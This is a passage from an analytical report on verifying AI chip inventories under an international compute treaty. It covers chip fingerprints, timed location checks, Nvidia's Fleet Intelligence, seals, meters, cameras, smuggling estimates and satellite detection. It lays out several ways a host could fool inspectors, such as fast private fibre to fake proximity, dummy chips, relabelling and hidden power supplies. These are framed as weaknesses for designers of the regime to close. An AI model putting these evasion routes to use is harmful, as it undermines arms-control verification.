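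Under a treaty, the host and the inspectorate could both certify each key when the chip enters the ledger, so the manufacturer could not later make the chip fail by withdrawing its approval. But both sides would still have to trust that the manufacturer created the key honestly and kept no copy.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

Manufacturers can't make two chips exactly alike. Small differences in the transistors make one circuit slightly faster than another, or make a memory cell more likely to start up as a 1 than a 0. A physical unclonable function (PUF) derives an identity from these differences. At enrolment, a trusted party records the chip's responses to a set of challenges. An inspector later repeats a challenge and compares the new response with the record. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026),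 a review, explains that the chip produces each response on demand and doesn't store it permanently.

The responses vary a little each time, so the inspector has to decide how much difference to accept. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, read the memory of older Nvidia graphics processors just after they were switched on. On one processor, repeated readings differed from the first in about 5% of the bits. They tested 17 processors, and readings from different processors differed in 40% to 60% of the bits.

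An inspector could accept two readings as coming from the same chip if they differ in fewer than 25% of their bits. If the bits are independent, two different chips should disagree on about 500 bits in every 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 16. A false match would need fewer than 250 disagreements, which is practically impossible. But the method depended on access that Nvidia later removed. A newer driver appeared to clear much of the memory, and Van Aubel and colleagues could not get the readings from a newer card.

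Later methods measure how fast parts of the chip work. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) told identical graphics processors apart by small speed differences among their internal units. Tee and Happel tested a related idea on 24 Nvidia H200 data-centre accelerators rented from a cloud provider. Their program makes a chip's units race to increase a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it forms the fingerprint. The verifier supplies a number, called a seed, that changes the race, so a recorded response to an old seed is no use.

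They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, at about 2.9 seconds a run. Eight runs served as the reference and two as the test. The table gives their results beside those of other published tests.

| Test | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Van Aubel and colleagues, 17 older graphics processors | Memory contents at power-on | About 5% of bits differ on one chip, 40% to 60% between chips |
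| Graphics-processor design in Li and Merchant's survey | Arithmetic errors when the chip runs too fast | On average 9.9% of bits differ on one chip, 55.6% between chips |
| Tee and Happel, one run | Order of access to a counter | Right chip in 98.8% of cases (95% confidence interval 97.3% to 99.5%) |
| Tee and Happel, better of two runs | Order of access to a counter | Right chip in 100% of cases (98.5% to 100%) |

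The survey in the table, *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026), covers 37 designs that need only software. Li and Merchant warn that researchers tested the designs under different conditions, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

The H200 result is promising but not yet good enough for an inspectorate. At an error rate of 1.2%, checking 296 chips with one run each would produce three or four wrong matches. Even with paired runs, the confidence interval includes an error rate of 1.5%, which would produce about four. Tee and Happel also asked only which of the 24 registered chips was the closest match. An unregistered chip would have a closest match too, so inspectors would need a cut-off for accepting matches and a measured rate of false acceptance.

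The false-match rate matters more when inspectors search a large database. *Texture to the Rescue* (2017), a study of fingerprints from the texture of paper, makes this point about matching one sheet against many. If two different chips match with probability p, the chance of at least one false match among n chips is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million, that chance is about 2% for a site with 20,000 chips and practically certain for 20.2 million. Inspectors should therefore use the serial number to find the ledger line, then compare the fingerprint only with that line.

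Tee and Happel designed their method to confirm a chip's location from a distance, which requires precise timing. An inspector beside an unplugged server could accept less precise timing. But Tee and Happel have not established that the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes, or that a forger couldn't simulate a chip's response. Because the chip's inner workings are proprietary, they developed the program largely by trial and error, which makes its security hard to judge.

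Inspectors could use each seed on a chip only once and would have to keep the unused ones secret. Enrolling a chip with 100 seeds, at eight runs each, would take about 39 minutes at the factory.

Li and Merchant are cautious about whether software fingerprints are ready. They focus on small devices outside data centres, but their objections apply to accelerators too. They found that nobody had demonstrated a fingerprint based on circuit timing errors on an unmodified commercial processor. They also warn that someone who controls the driver or operating system may be able to record and replay responses or change the enrolment data. In a data centre, the host's staff have that control, so inspectors would at least have to start the server from software that both sides had checked, and keep the enrolment records themselves.

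### Photographs of packages and boards

Inspectors could also photograph an accelerator's package or circuit board and compare the picture with one taken at the factory. They would compare random details, such as the grain of the plastic or the exact shape of the solder. A forger would have to reproduce those details or move the photographed part to a dummy. The strict reading might permit this method because inspectors would read nothing from the chip electronically, and it is the strongest kind of identification that might be permitted.

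Factories already inspect boards by camera. According to *FPIC* (2022), software usually aligns the picture with one of a reference board, picks out features and looks for differences. This can reveal an altered or badly made board, but a second genuine board of the same model would pass. Some researchers have tried to identify individual components, which is closer to what keeping a ledger requires.

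Labels designed for the purpose can be very distinctive. *Unclonable anti-counterfeiting labels based on microlens arrays and luminescent microparticles* (2021) reports odds of about 10^-15 both for accepting a wrong label and for rejecting a right one. These odds come from fitting bell curves to image comparisons and extending the tails, so they are accurate only if the curves hold far beyond the data. A host might also move a genuine label to a dummy, so the label would have to break on removal. Even then, it would identify only the surface beneath it.

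Photographing the package itself would avoid the problem that someone could move a label, but a heat sink usually covers the package. Technicians would have to remove and refit the heat sink, which takes time and could mark the surface the inspector needs to compare.

### How close these methods are to use

Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy rates several of the measures that an identity check would need:

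| Measure | Rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Chip registry with unique identifiers | Near-term |
| Attestation built on present commercial hardware | Near-term |
| Attestation that resists a state with physical access | Needs research |

Ansari, the sole author, collected proposals published from 2022 to 2026 and merged overlapping ones, which left 20 mechanisms. Ansari adapted the ratings from a nine-level scale of technology readiness. "Deployable now" means levels 7 to 9, where working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" means levels 4 to 6, where mechanisms still need engineering but not basic research. Mechanisms at levels 2 and 3 need research, and those at level 1 are speculative. Ansari rated the most advanced publicly described version of each mechanism and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

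The ratings are one researcher's reading of the literature. Ansari did not survey experts or run tests, and acknowledges that secret or proprietary work may be further along. The categories are also too broad to show how ready an identity check is. The attestation entry covers licences that an outside authority must renew, so a signature that an inspector checks over a cable has no separate rating. Ansari mentions PUFs only as a possible technique for the registry and says their security and feasibility need more study.

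A registry of new chips could start with signing keys and add physical fingerprints later. The millions of accelerators already in use are harder to register because no inspector recorded their keys or fingerprints at the factory. Inspectors could record these on the first visit and use them to recognise the same chips on the next. For chips that can sign, the manufacturer's certificate would be the main evidence that the host hadn't substituted a fake before the inspectors arrived.

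## Confirming where chips are and whether they run

When an inspector identifies an accelerator, its ledger entry is certain only for that day. The host could move the chip the next morning, or restart a hall it had agreed to keep idle. The inspectorate therefore needs evidence about the time between visits. The design rule forbids methods that collect this evidence over a network from abroad, such as one Nvidia already uses with its customers. Other methods rely on people, cameras, seals and meters at the site.

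### What a timed reply proves

In a timed location check, a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number to sign and records how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. A round trip of 1 ms therefore allows 200 km of travel in total, 100 km each way, so the chip must be within 100 km of the landmark. In general:

greatest distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in ms

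| Round trip | Greatest distance | Area of the circle | Country of about that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 31,000 km² | Belgium |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 785,000 km² | Turkey |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 3.1 million km² | India |

Radio signals travel nearly 300 km per millisecond. A verifier who suspects that the host has built a radio link should therefore assume that the chip could be up to 150 km away for each millisecond of round-trip time.

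The reply time sets a maximum distance, so the chip must be within a circle around the landmark. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 1 ms, the chip could be in Singapore, in the Malaysian state of Johor or on the Indonesian island of Batam. A second landmark in another city gives a second circle, and the chip must be where the two overlap. The overlap is still far larger than a building, because real replies always take longer than the physical minimum.

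Suppose a chip is 30 km from the landmark. A straight cable would give a round trip of 0.3 ms, but the real cable follows a 60 km route, which takes 0.6 ms. Routers add 0.5 ms, and the chip spends 2 ms computing its signature. The reply arrives after 3.1 ms, so the verifier can conclude only that the chip is within 310 km. Repeating the check helps because congestion can only add delay, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit. The verifier could also subtract the 2 ms of signing time, lowering the limit to 110 km. But if the host found a way to sign in 1 ms, it could move the chip 100 km further away without the verifier noticing.

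A host that deliberately adds delay only enlarges the circle in which the chip could be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the possible area might then span the whole globe, which would itself be a warning sign. A cheat gains more by making a distant chip look close, which Avellar and Grunewald warn is possible with unused private fibre and other fast connections. This works if the verifier assumes ordinary internet delays when converting time into distance. Using the physical limit on signal speed instead prevents the deception but makes the circles larger.

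The host could also take over a landmark and falsify its measurements, or extract the chip's key and put it in another device near the landmark. Tee and Happel designed their fingerprints to remove the risk of key extraction.

Timing helps against a dummy that forwards questions to the real chip elsewhere, because each 100 km between the two adds at least a millisecond. It wouldn't expose the dummy if the real chip were hidden in a building across town. It also works only on chips that are switched on and connected to a network, so it can't locate chips in a truck or a warehouse, or a stolen chip in a laboratory with no outside connection. Satellite navigation is no substitute, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, because its signals are too weak to get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake.

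### The H100 demonstration and the cost of landmarks

Transformer reports that researchers have demonstrated timed checks on H100s, using landmark servers rented through Google's cloud. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype rudimentary. Neither account gives the number of chips, the distances or the size of the errors, so the demonstration is evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but it doesn't show how accurately the check can locate the chip.

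The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page that argues for an American bill on location checks, puts the precision of such checks at about 50 miles (80 km). That precision would require a reply within 0.8 ms, not counting any time allowed for signing, and a landmark well within 80 km of every data centre.

A dense network of landmarks would still be cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, estimates that the world would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each. That comes to between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, and Avellar and Grunewald add less than $1 million for developing the chips' firmware. Spread over 20.2 million chips, $12.5 million a year is about 62 cents per chip. An earlier IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes a software-only system that would cost under $1 million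 to set up and run for several years. IAPS says such a system is much less precise than satellite navigation but precise enough for export controls.

That seems right for export controls, where the main question is whether a chip has gone to a prohibited country. China's Hainan island is more than 1,900 km from Singapore, so a reply over fibre that reaches a Singapore landmark within 19 ms rules out Hainan and the mainland beyond it. But a timed check can't confirm that a chip is in the particular building listed in the ledger.

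The same difference affects the cost comparison by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, because its analysts were studying how well these methods enforce American export controls. The summary on CSET's *export controls* page rates timed checks as more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommends combining timed checks with a small number of inspections. Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, dates the finding to September 2026 and reports that timed checks were also the cheapest option. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) names the analysts as Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen.

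An export agency has to follow chips to customers all over the world, whereas a treaty like MIRI's would gather them at fewer sites. If one inspection cost $10,000 (an invented figure), the $12.5 million for landmarks would pay for 1,250 inspections a year, enough to visit 100 sites every month or 5,000 sites once every four years. CSET's conclusion therefore applies to a treaty only if the chips stay scattered and the parties care more about which country a chip is in than which building.

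### What Fleet Intelligence does

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025 as a tool for running large data centres, and now also uses it against smuggling. The data-centre operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server, and the agent sends readings to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Nvidia, the readings cover power use, temperature, how busy each accelerator is, the health of its connections, hardware faults, and the versions of its drivers and firmware. The tool is free, and anyone can inspect the agent's code.

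The service also checks, once a day or on request, that each chip is genuine and its configuration unaltered. The chip signs a set of measurements, and an Nvidia server compares them with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. This check works on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Operators can use the service to monitor H100s but not to prove they are genuine.

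Before the tool's release, an Nvidia official told reporters that the tool would estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the released version as using both these delays and data from the servers. Nvidia has confirmed that the tool can show which country a chip is in, Infobae reports.

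On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement covers "some overseas cloud providers", which would use the tool to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. Nvidia did not announce a start date or explain how it would check locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also did not disclose any penalties for refusing.

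Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). That is a large number for a service of this kind, but only about 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate of the world's frontier chips. It counts the chips that have the tool's software agent and doesn't show how many diverted chips the agent has exposed. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites after delivery, so it isn't relying on software alone.

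Fleet Intelligence meets the design rule's ban on disabling chips, since its agent only reads data and can't change a server's settings. It breaks the bans on reading and locating chips from a distance, because Nvidia, an outside party under the rule, receives live data and estimates where the chips are. Operators install the agent and could presumably remove it, but those that want to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips may not feel free to.

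Parties to a treaty could adapt the tool to fit the loose reading. The agent can already write sample output to a local file. A version for inspectors could keep all its readings at the site until the next visit, and the host could send out only the signed results of the daily integrity check. The inspectorate would itself compare those results with the expected values. But Nvidia describes signatures only for the integrity measurements, so the host's staff might be able to edit the power and temperature readings before inspectors saw them.

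Chips can also check on one another. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes neighbouring systems that repeatedly check whether the others are still present. Outsiders can then tell that the machines are still together, but not where they are. A thief would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. A government could do that, so at least one of the devices would have to be fixed to the building under a seal. The loose reading would allow this arrangement if the host kept the log for inspectors.

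### Inspectors and video

Avellar and Grunewald rate ways of checking where exported chips are. The last column below adds how each fits the design rule.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | Fits the design rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Return of chosen chips at short notice | High | Relatively invasive | Yes, if the host can attend the examination |
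| Timed location check | High | Not invasive | No |
| Video inspection by fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Only if the pictures stay at the site until a visit |
| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | Relatively invasive | Not if live |
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Yes |

"High" means state-linked buyers, companies that hide behind shell firms, and brokers who resell to prohibited customers would find the method hard to evade. "Medium" means a sophisticated actor could evade it. Avellar and Grunewald based the ratings on their own judgement, not on tests.

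They also assume a weaker opponent than a treaty would face. A company that hides chips from its government has to rent its cables and buildings, whereas a host government can lay private fibre, tell the police to keep people away from a building, and order a cloud company to cooperate. The high rating for timed checks therefore looks generous. The "access" column is also written from a company's point of view. It covers only entry to premises and exposure of sensitive data, so a timed check is rated "not invasive". A government that objects to foreigners locating its chips would probably rank a timed check as more intrusive than a visit.

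On-site inspection gives the strongest evidence because inspectors can handle the equipment. In Avellar and Grunewald's procedure, the company first sends an inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will accompany the inspectors. On arrival, inspectors check those people's credentials, check labels for tampering, and test that the machines work. A visit can be useful even without a list of serial numbers, because inspectors can see if a building is plainly too small to hold the number of chips the company claims.

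In a directed video walkthrough, a member of the host's staff carries a camera through the data centre while a remote auditor gives instructions, such as to turn left, open a particular rack, read out a serial number or hold up a code. Unpredictable instructions make it harder to substitute a recording or a video generated by AI during the call. Signed time and location data in the video make faking it harder still. But the auditor can't unplug a server or feel whether it is warm, and a government could fill a real hall with dummy hardware.

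Walkthroughs are cheap enough to hold every week, but the design rule, read literally, forbids them because the auditor reads chip labels remotely. Some hosts might accept an exception, since their own staff hold the camera and can end the call. The treaty would have to include that exception explicitly, or the parties would argue about what the rule means the first time a host refused a walkthrough.

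Fixed cameras run continuously. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each one in view of another, so that a second camera records anyone who covers a lens. Each camera would also sign its pictures with its own key. Laser scanners can add a virtual fence around the racks, as nuclear inspectors do at their sites. A forger would then have to deceive both the cameras and the scanners at once.

A camera that stores one picture a minute would have about 130,000 between quarterly visits, so inspectors would need software to find the ones that show movement. Cameras are better at catching the removal of whole servers than of single accelerators. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, and nobody could wheel one through a monitored door unseen, whereas a single accelerator fits in a rucksack. Taking whole servers is also the quickest way to steal a useful number of chips.

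### Seals and power meters

Seals are best for equipment that nobody should touch. At the failure rate given earlier, technicians at the example site with 20,000 chips would replace an accelerator about every four days, and they would also have to replace failed fans, disks and power supplies. If inspectors sealed the running racks, technicians would keep breaking the seals to make these repairs, and an inspector would have to be there to replace them. Technicians would seldom have an innocent reason to break a seal in a hall that the host has agreed to leave idle.

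Inspectors can seal disconnected power plugs and empty network ports as well as rack doors. An intact seal on the plug shows that nobody has reconnected the server. An intact seal on the port shows that nobody has linked the server to others, so it can't have joined a large training run even if it was on. Inspectors should also check the back and sides of the rack, since someone could bypass a door seal by unscrewing a panel.

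A power meter can show that a hall is off without taking any data from the chips. Nvidia rates its own server with eight H100s at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 2,500 at the example site would draw about 25 megawatts at full load. If the meter has barely moved when inspectors return, the servers were off.

Meters are much better at confirming that a hall is off than that it is running at some agreed level. If a hall draws 25 megawatts, a measurement error of 1% is 250 kilowatts, enough to hide about 25 servers, or 200 chips. In a hall that is off, the only uncertainty comes from lights, pumps and other small loads. If these vary by 100 kilowatts, they could hide about ten servers, or 80 chips. Eighty H100s would need nearly five months to reach the 10^24 operations that MIRI's draft forbids, and about 40 years to reach 10^26. Idle servers also draw substantial power, which could hide a smaller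 number of busy ones, so a treaty should require machines to be off, not just idle.

A power meter doesn't measure power that reaches the hall another way, such as from a generator or a second cable, so inspectors have to trace the wiring and seal the switchboard. An empty hall also uses as little power as one full of machines that are switched off, so only a count or unbroken seals can show that the chips are still there.

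The strict reading excludes electronic meters, but negotiators could reasonably exempt a simple one outside the hall that an inspector reads by eye. It would measure the building's electricity supply, which most hosts already report to their power company.

### Evidence for each status

| Declared condition | What confirms it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In transit | Notices from sender and receiver, then a check on arrival | Nobody can see the chip on the way |
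| Installed | Count of servers and a random identity check | Someone removes the chip after the visit |
| Stored | Count of crates, some of them opened, then seals on the crates | The crates that inspectors did not open hold dummies |
| Sealed | Unbroken seal with the number in the ledger | The host copied the seal or found another way in |
| Off | Sealed power plugs and a meter that has barely moved | A second power supply |
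| Under repair | Repair record and an identity check at the workshop | The fault is an excuse to keep the chip out of its rack |
| Destroyed | Identity check, then shredding in front of an inspector | The host shreds a dummy |

"Off" describes how the machines are being used more than their lifecycle stage, so the ledger could record it alongside "installed" or "sealed". The other conditions are ordinary ledger statuses.

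Stored chips are the easiest to check over a long period. Inspectors open a random sample of crates, identify the chips inside and seal every crate. On later visits, they only have to examine the seals and reopen a few crates in case someone has bypassed the seals. Timed checks and Fleet Intelligence can't check stored chips, because they have no power.

Destruction is the hardest to confirm, even though an inspector watches it, because the best proof of a chip's identity is a signature from the chip, and a dead chip can't sign. A host could put a real chip's label on a dummy, declare it dead and have it shredded, while the working chip went to a hidden site. Inspectors could compare the package with a photograph from the factory, where one exists. They could also track how many chips are reported dead. If about 90 accelerators fail each year at the example site, chance alone would rarely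 push the figure above 110. A host that reported 300 would have to explain the excess, but an extra ten a year would probably go unnoticed.

### How long a removal could go unnoticed

Suppose the host removes 200 of the 20,000 chips the day after an inspection.

| Method | Time until outsiders could notice |
|---|---|
| Full count once a year on a fixed date | Nearly a year |
| Four visits a year on random dates, 296 checks each | A little over three months on average |
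| 296 return requests spread over a year | About four months on average |
| Weekly video walkthrough | A week or more, depending on which racks the auditor chooses |
| Seals, or cameras that store their pictures | The next visit |
| Inspectors who live nearby and walk the aisles daily | About a day for whole servers, longer for single chips |
| Daily timed check | About a day if the chips go far away, perhaps never if they stay in the same city |
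| Live cameras | Minutes, if someone is watching |

When the inspectorate asks an owner to return a chip, the chip it names has a 1% chance of being a missing one. The inspectorate would need about 100 requests on average to name a missing chip, which takes four months at that pace. The 24 to 48 hours that the owner has to deliver the chip add little to that time.

Even random visits are likely to miss a training run that takes only weeks. If inspectors make four visits a year at random times, there is a 79% chance that none falls within a given three-week run. They would need to make about 52 visits a year to have a 95% chance of at least one visit during the run.

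Seals, stored pictures and on-site meters improve the evidence that inspectors find, but they don't shorten the wait for the next visit. This delay is the main drawback of keeping all the evidence at the site. An electronic seal might record that someone opened a rack on 9 March, but if the next visit is in June, nobody abroad learns of it until then.

Resident inspectors would shorten the wait without violating the rule under either reading. They are practical at the largest sites, where a few people can watch tens of thousands of chips, but not at hundreds of small ones. Under the loose reading, the host could instead send a signed daily message with the meter reading, the state of the electronic seals and the results of the chips' integrity checks. The host would send the message at a fixed hour so that it could not also serve as a location check. A host that had removed chips would have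 to forge the message or fail to send it.

A missing message should lead to a visit, but networks also fail because of ordinary faults. If 100 sites each missed one daily message in a thousand, inspectors would face about 37 false alarms a year. Waiting for a second missed message would cut that number sharply but delay each visit by a day. Some false alarms would remain, because a fault that stops one day's message can easily last into the next.

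## Chips missing from the ledger

Seals, meters and daily messages cover only the chips that a host has listed. If the host leaves out a whole hall of accelerators, inspectors can sample the listed chips for years without learning of it, much as inspectors in Iraq kept finding all of the declared fuel. To judge whether a list is complete, they need a separate estimate of how many chips should exist, or a way to find undeclared buildings. Researchers have tried both, mostly with public data.

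### What sales data show

Koopmanschap and Barten take the world's stock to be 20.2 million chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to named companies and assigned another 1.12 million to customers in China as a group. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

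They write "chips", but they almost certainly mean H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at around 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. The number of physical chips could be quite different. Epoch AI's median estimates for the first quarter of 2024 add up to about 1.75 million chips with the capacity of only 0.92 million H100s. Newer chips can have more capacity than an H100. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of the accelerators it supplies to Google, with the capacity of 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. A ledger has one line for each physical chip, so it needs one total for the number of chips and another for their capacity.

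The 20.2 million figure is approximate even as a measure of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers five designers and doesn't subtract retired chips, and in most of its ranges for a given chip and quarter, the high end is about twice the low end. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it hadn't subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, roughly the size of Epoch AI's error, and they treat that remainder as a rough upper bound on the largest possible hidden cluster.

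An error of 0.1% in the total is about 20,000 H100-equivalents, enough for more than 1,200 clusters at the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's draft. Running at half their top speed, 20,000 H100s in one building would take about 14 hours to reach 10^24 operations, which the draft bans.

The stock has also grown quickly since the end of 2025, the date of these figures. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled during 2025, and that the capacity sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales kept growing at that rate, the total would reach roughly 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and an error of 0.1% would be 50,000 H100-equivalents.

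Locating chips is harder than identifying their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% for chips at identified sites matches Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 large American data centres. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. That is fast progress for researchers who rely on news, satellite pictures, building permits and company statements. But they started with the largest and most visible sites, so the remaining 56% will probably take more work per chip.

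### What smuggling shows

American export controls are one test of how many chips can disappear from sales records. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and several researchers have tried to estimate how many arrived anyway.

An often quoted estimate from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, is that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a 90% range of 20,000 to 800,000. As part of that work, CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers mentioned their stock, server listings averaged about 1,200 chips and listings for separate cards about 400. That implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

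Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling in two ways. The first counts chips diverted from legal trade. It adds up the quantities alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounts them for claims that may be false or exaggerated, and scales the result up for smuggling that nobody noticed. The second counts sales on the grey market inside China. It multiplies the number of sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by the chips each one sells in a year (204 to 12,000), then allows for buyers who don't use a middleman.

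| Estimate | Period | Middle estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| Epoch AI, from diversion | To end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from resale | To end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

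The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's middle guess is 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If the true allegations covered 200,000 chips, the total would be 250,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 2 million at a rate of 10%. The estimates are also less independent than they appear in the table, because Epoch AI based its resale calculation on the CNAS model and used some of the same cases in both of its own estimates.

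Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the capacity in the allegations. One is the 2026 Super Micro prosecution, in which the defendants allegedly sold servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company that sent them on to China. Prosecutors allege in the indictment that most of the servers reached China, but they specify only $510 million worth, in April and May 2025. The case has not reached a verdict, so the amount is unsettled.

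In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted servers equivalent to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A ledger should expose a gap like this one of about 50,000, but the count alone doesn't show where those processors are or whether anyone broke the law. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, says the company's owners may have ties to China. C4ADS also searched Chinese procurement records and Asian trade data for restricted chips. It found 56 in purchases by universities and research institutes and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total. Such public records can prove that a route exists, but they fall far short of a full count.

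Trade statistics give a broader check because two countries record the same goods. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the ratio of value to capacity in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Customs officers may have classified some of the servers differently, and some of the chips may also appear in the allegations. A treaty ledger would compare senders' notices with receivers' in the same way, using serial numbers instead of dollar values.

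In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied that diversion was a real problem and told lawmakers that customers "monitor themselves very carefully", according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*. After the Super Micro indictment, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren called such statements "materially false or misleading". Nvidia denied any knowledge of the scheme and said enforcement was rigorous and effective. The company has a commercial reason to play down diversion, and Huang's denial is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's own count at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is only about 3% of the world's stock, which a chip company might reasonably call small, but it would fill more than 41,000 clusters of 16.

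### What satellites and power records can find

If sales records can't settle how many chips are missing, inspectors might look for the buildings that house them. Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025) identifies data centres in satellite pictures. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, about what 10,000 H100-equivalents draw. It missed all four sites below that level, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

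Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the total number of sites in the sample, and the perfect score means little without it. If Clymer's program found all of ten large sites, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With fifty sites, the limit would be about 6%. The four misses are also weak evidence that the program can't detect small sites, since a program that finds half of them would miss four in a row about one time in sixteen. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't say how often the program flags an ordinary building as a data centre. If it did so for one ordinary building in a hundred, a search of a million buildings would produce about 10,000 false leads.

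The researchers caution that a single study is enough to show that detection is possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, but not to establish the smallest size that anyone can detect. Intelligence agencies may do better than open research.

However, data centres below 10 megawatts are likely to be harder to find in satellite images. Analysts recognise data centres chiefly by their cooling equipment, and the smaller the site, the more that equipment looks like what other buildings use.

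| Size in H100-equivalents | Continuous power | What stands out from above | Data centres worldwide at or above that power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too large for the building | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little, since hospitals and hotels have similar units | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing | 10,000 to 30,000 |

The data centre counts come from a 2023 estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who thought their figure for the largest sites was probably too low.

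Electricity records are also less useful for finding small clusters. A power company would notice a steady load of 10 megawatts, but smelters, paper mills and chip plants also run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some far larger than 10 megawatts. A cluster drawing 0.1 megawatts would be hard to distinguish from millions of ordinary commercial customers. The inspectorate would also need the power company's cooperation, which a government breaking the treaty could withhold.

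Using both satellite images and electricity records leaves fewer sites undetected than using either alone. If satellites missed 20% of large sites and electricity records missed 30%, and the misses were independent, only 6% would escape both. But the misses are unlikely to be independent when a government is deliberately hiding a site. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to maintain, but they don't think anyone can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

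How much this matters depends on the treaty's threshold. Miotti and colleagues propose requiring licences for clusters that perform 10^17 operations a second, about 100 H100s, and banning those that perform 10^19, about 10,000 H100s. Aguirre's limits for licensing and bans are both ten times higher. Satellites could help enforce both proposed bans, at least against owners who aren't hiding their clusters, but not the licensing rules. The sites that Clymer's program reliably found were more than 600 times larger than MIRI's threshold of 16 H100s.

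### Counting at the factory

Inspectors' job would be much easier if they counted chips before anyone could hide them. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all advanced logic dies, the parts that do the calculating, and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that this concentration makes it feasible to track every new chip from production to a monitored site, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

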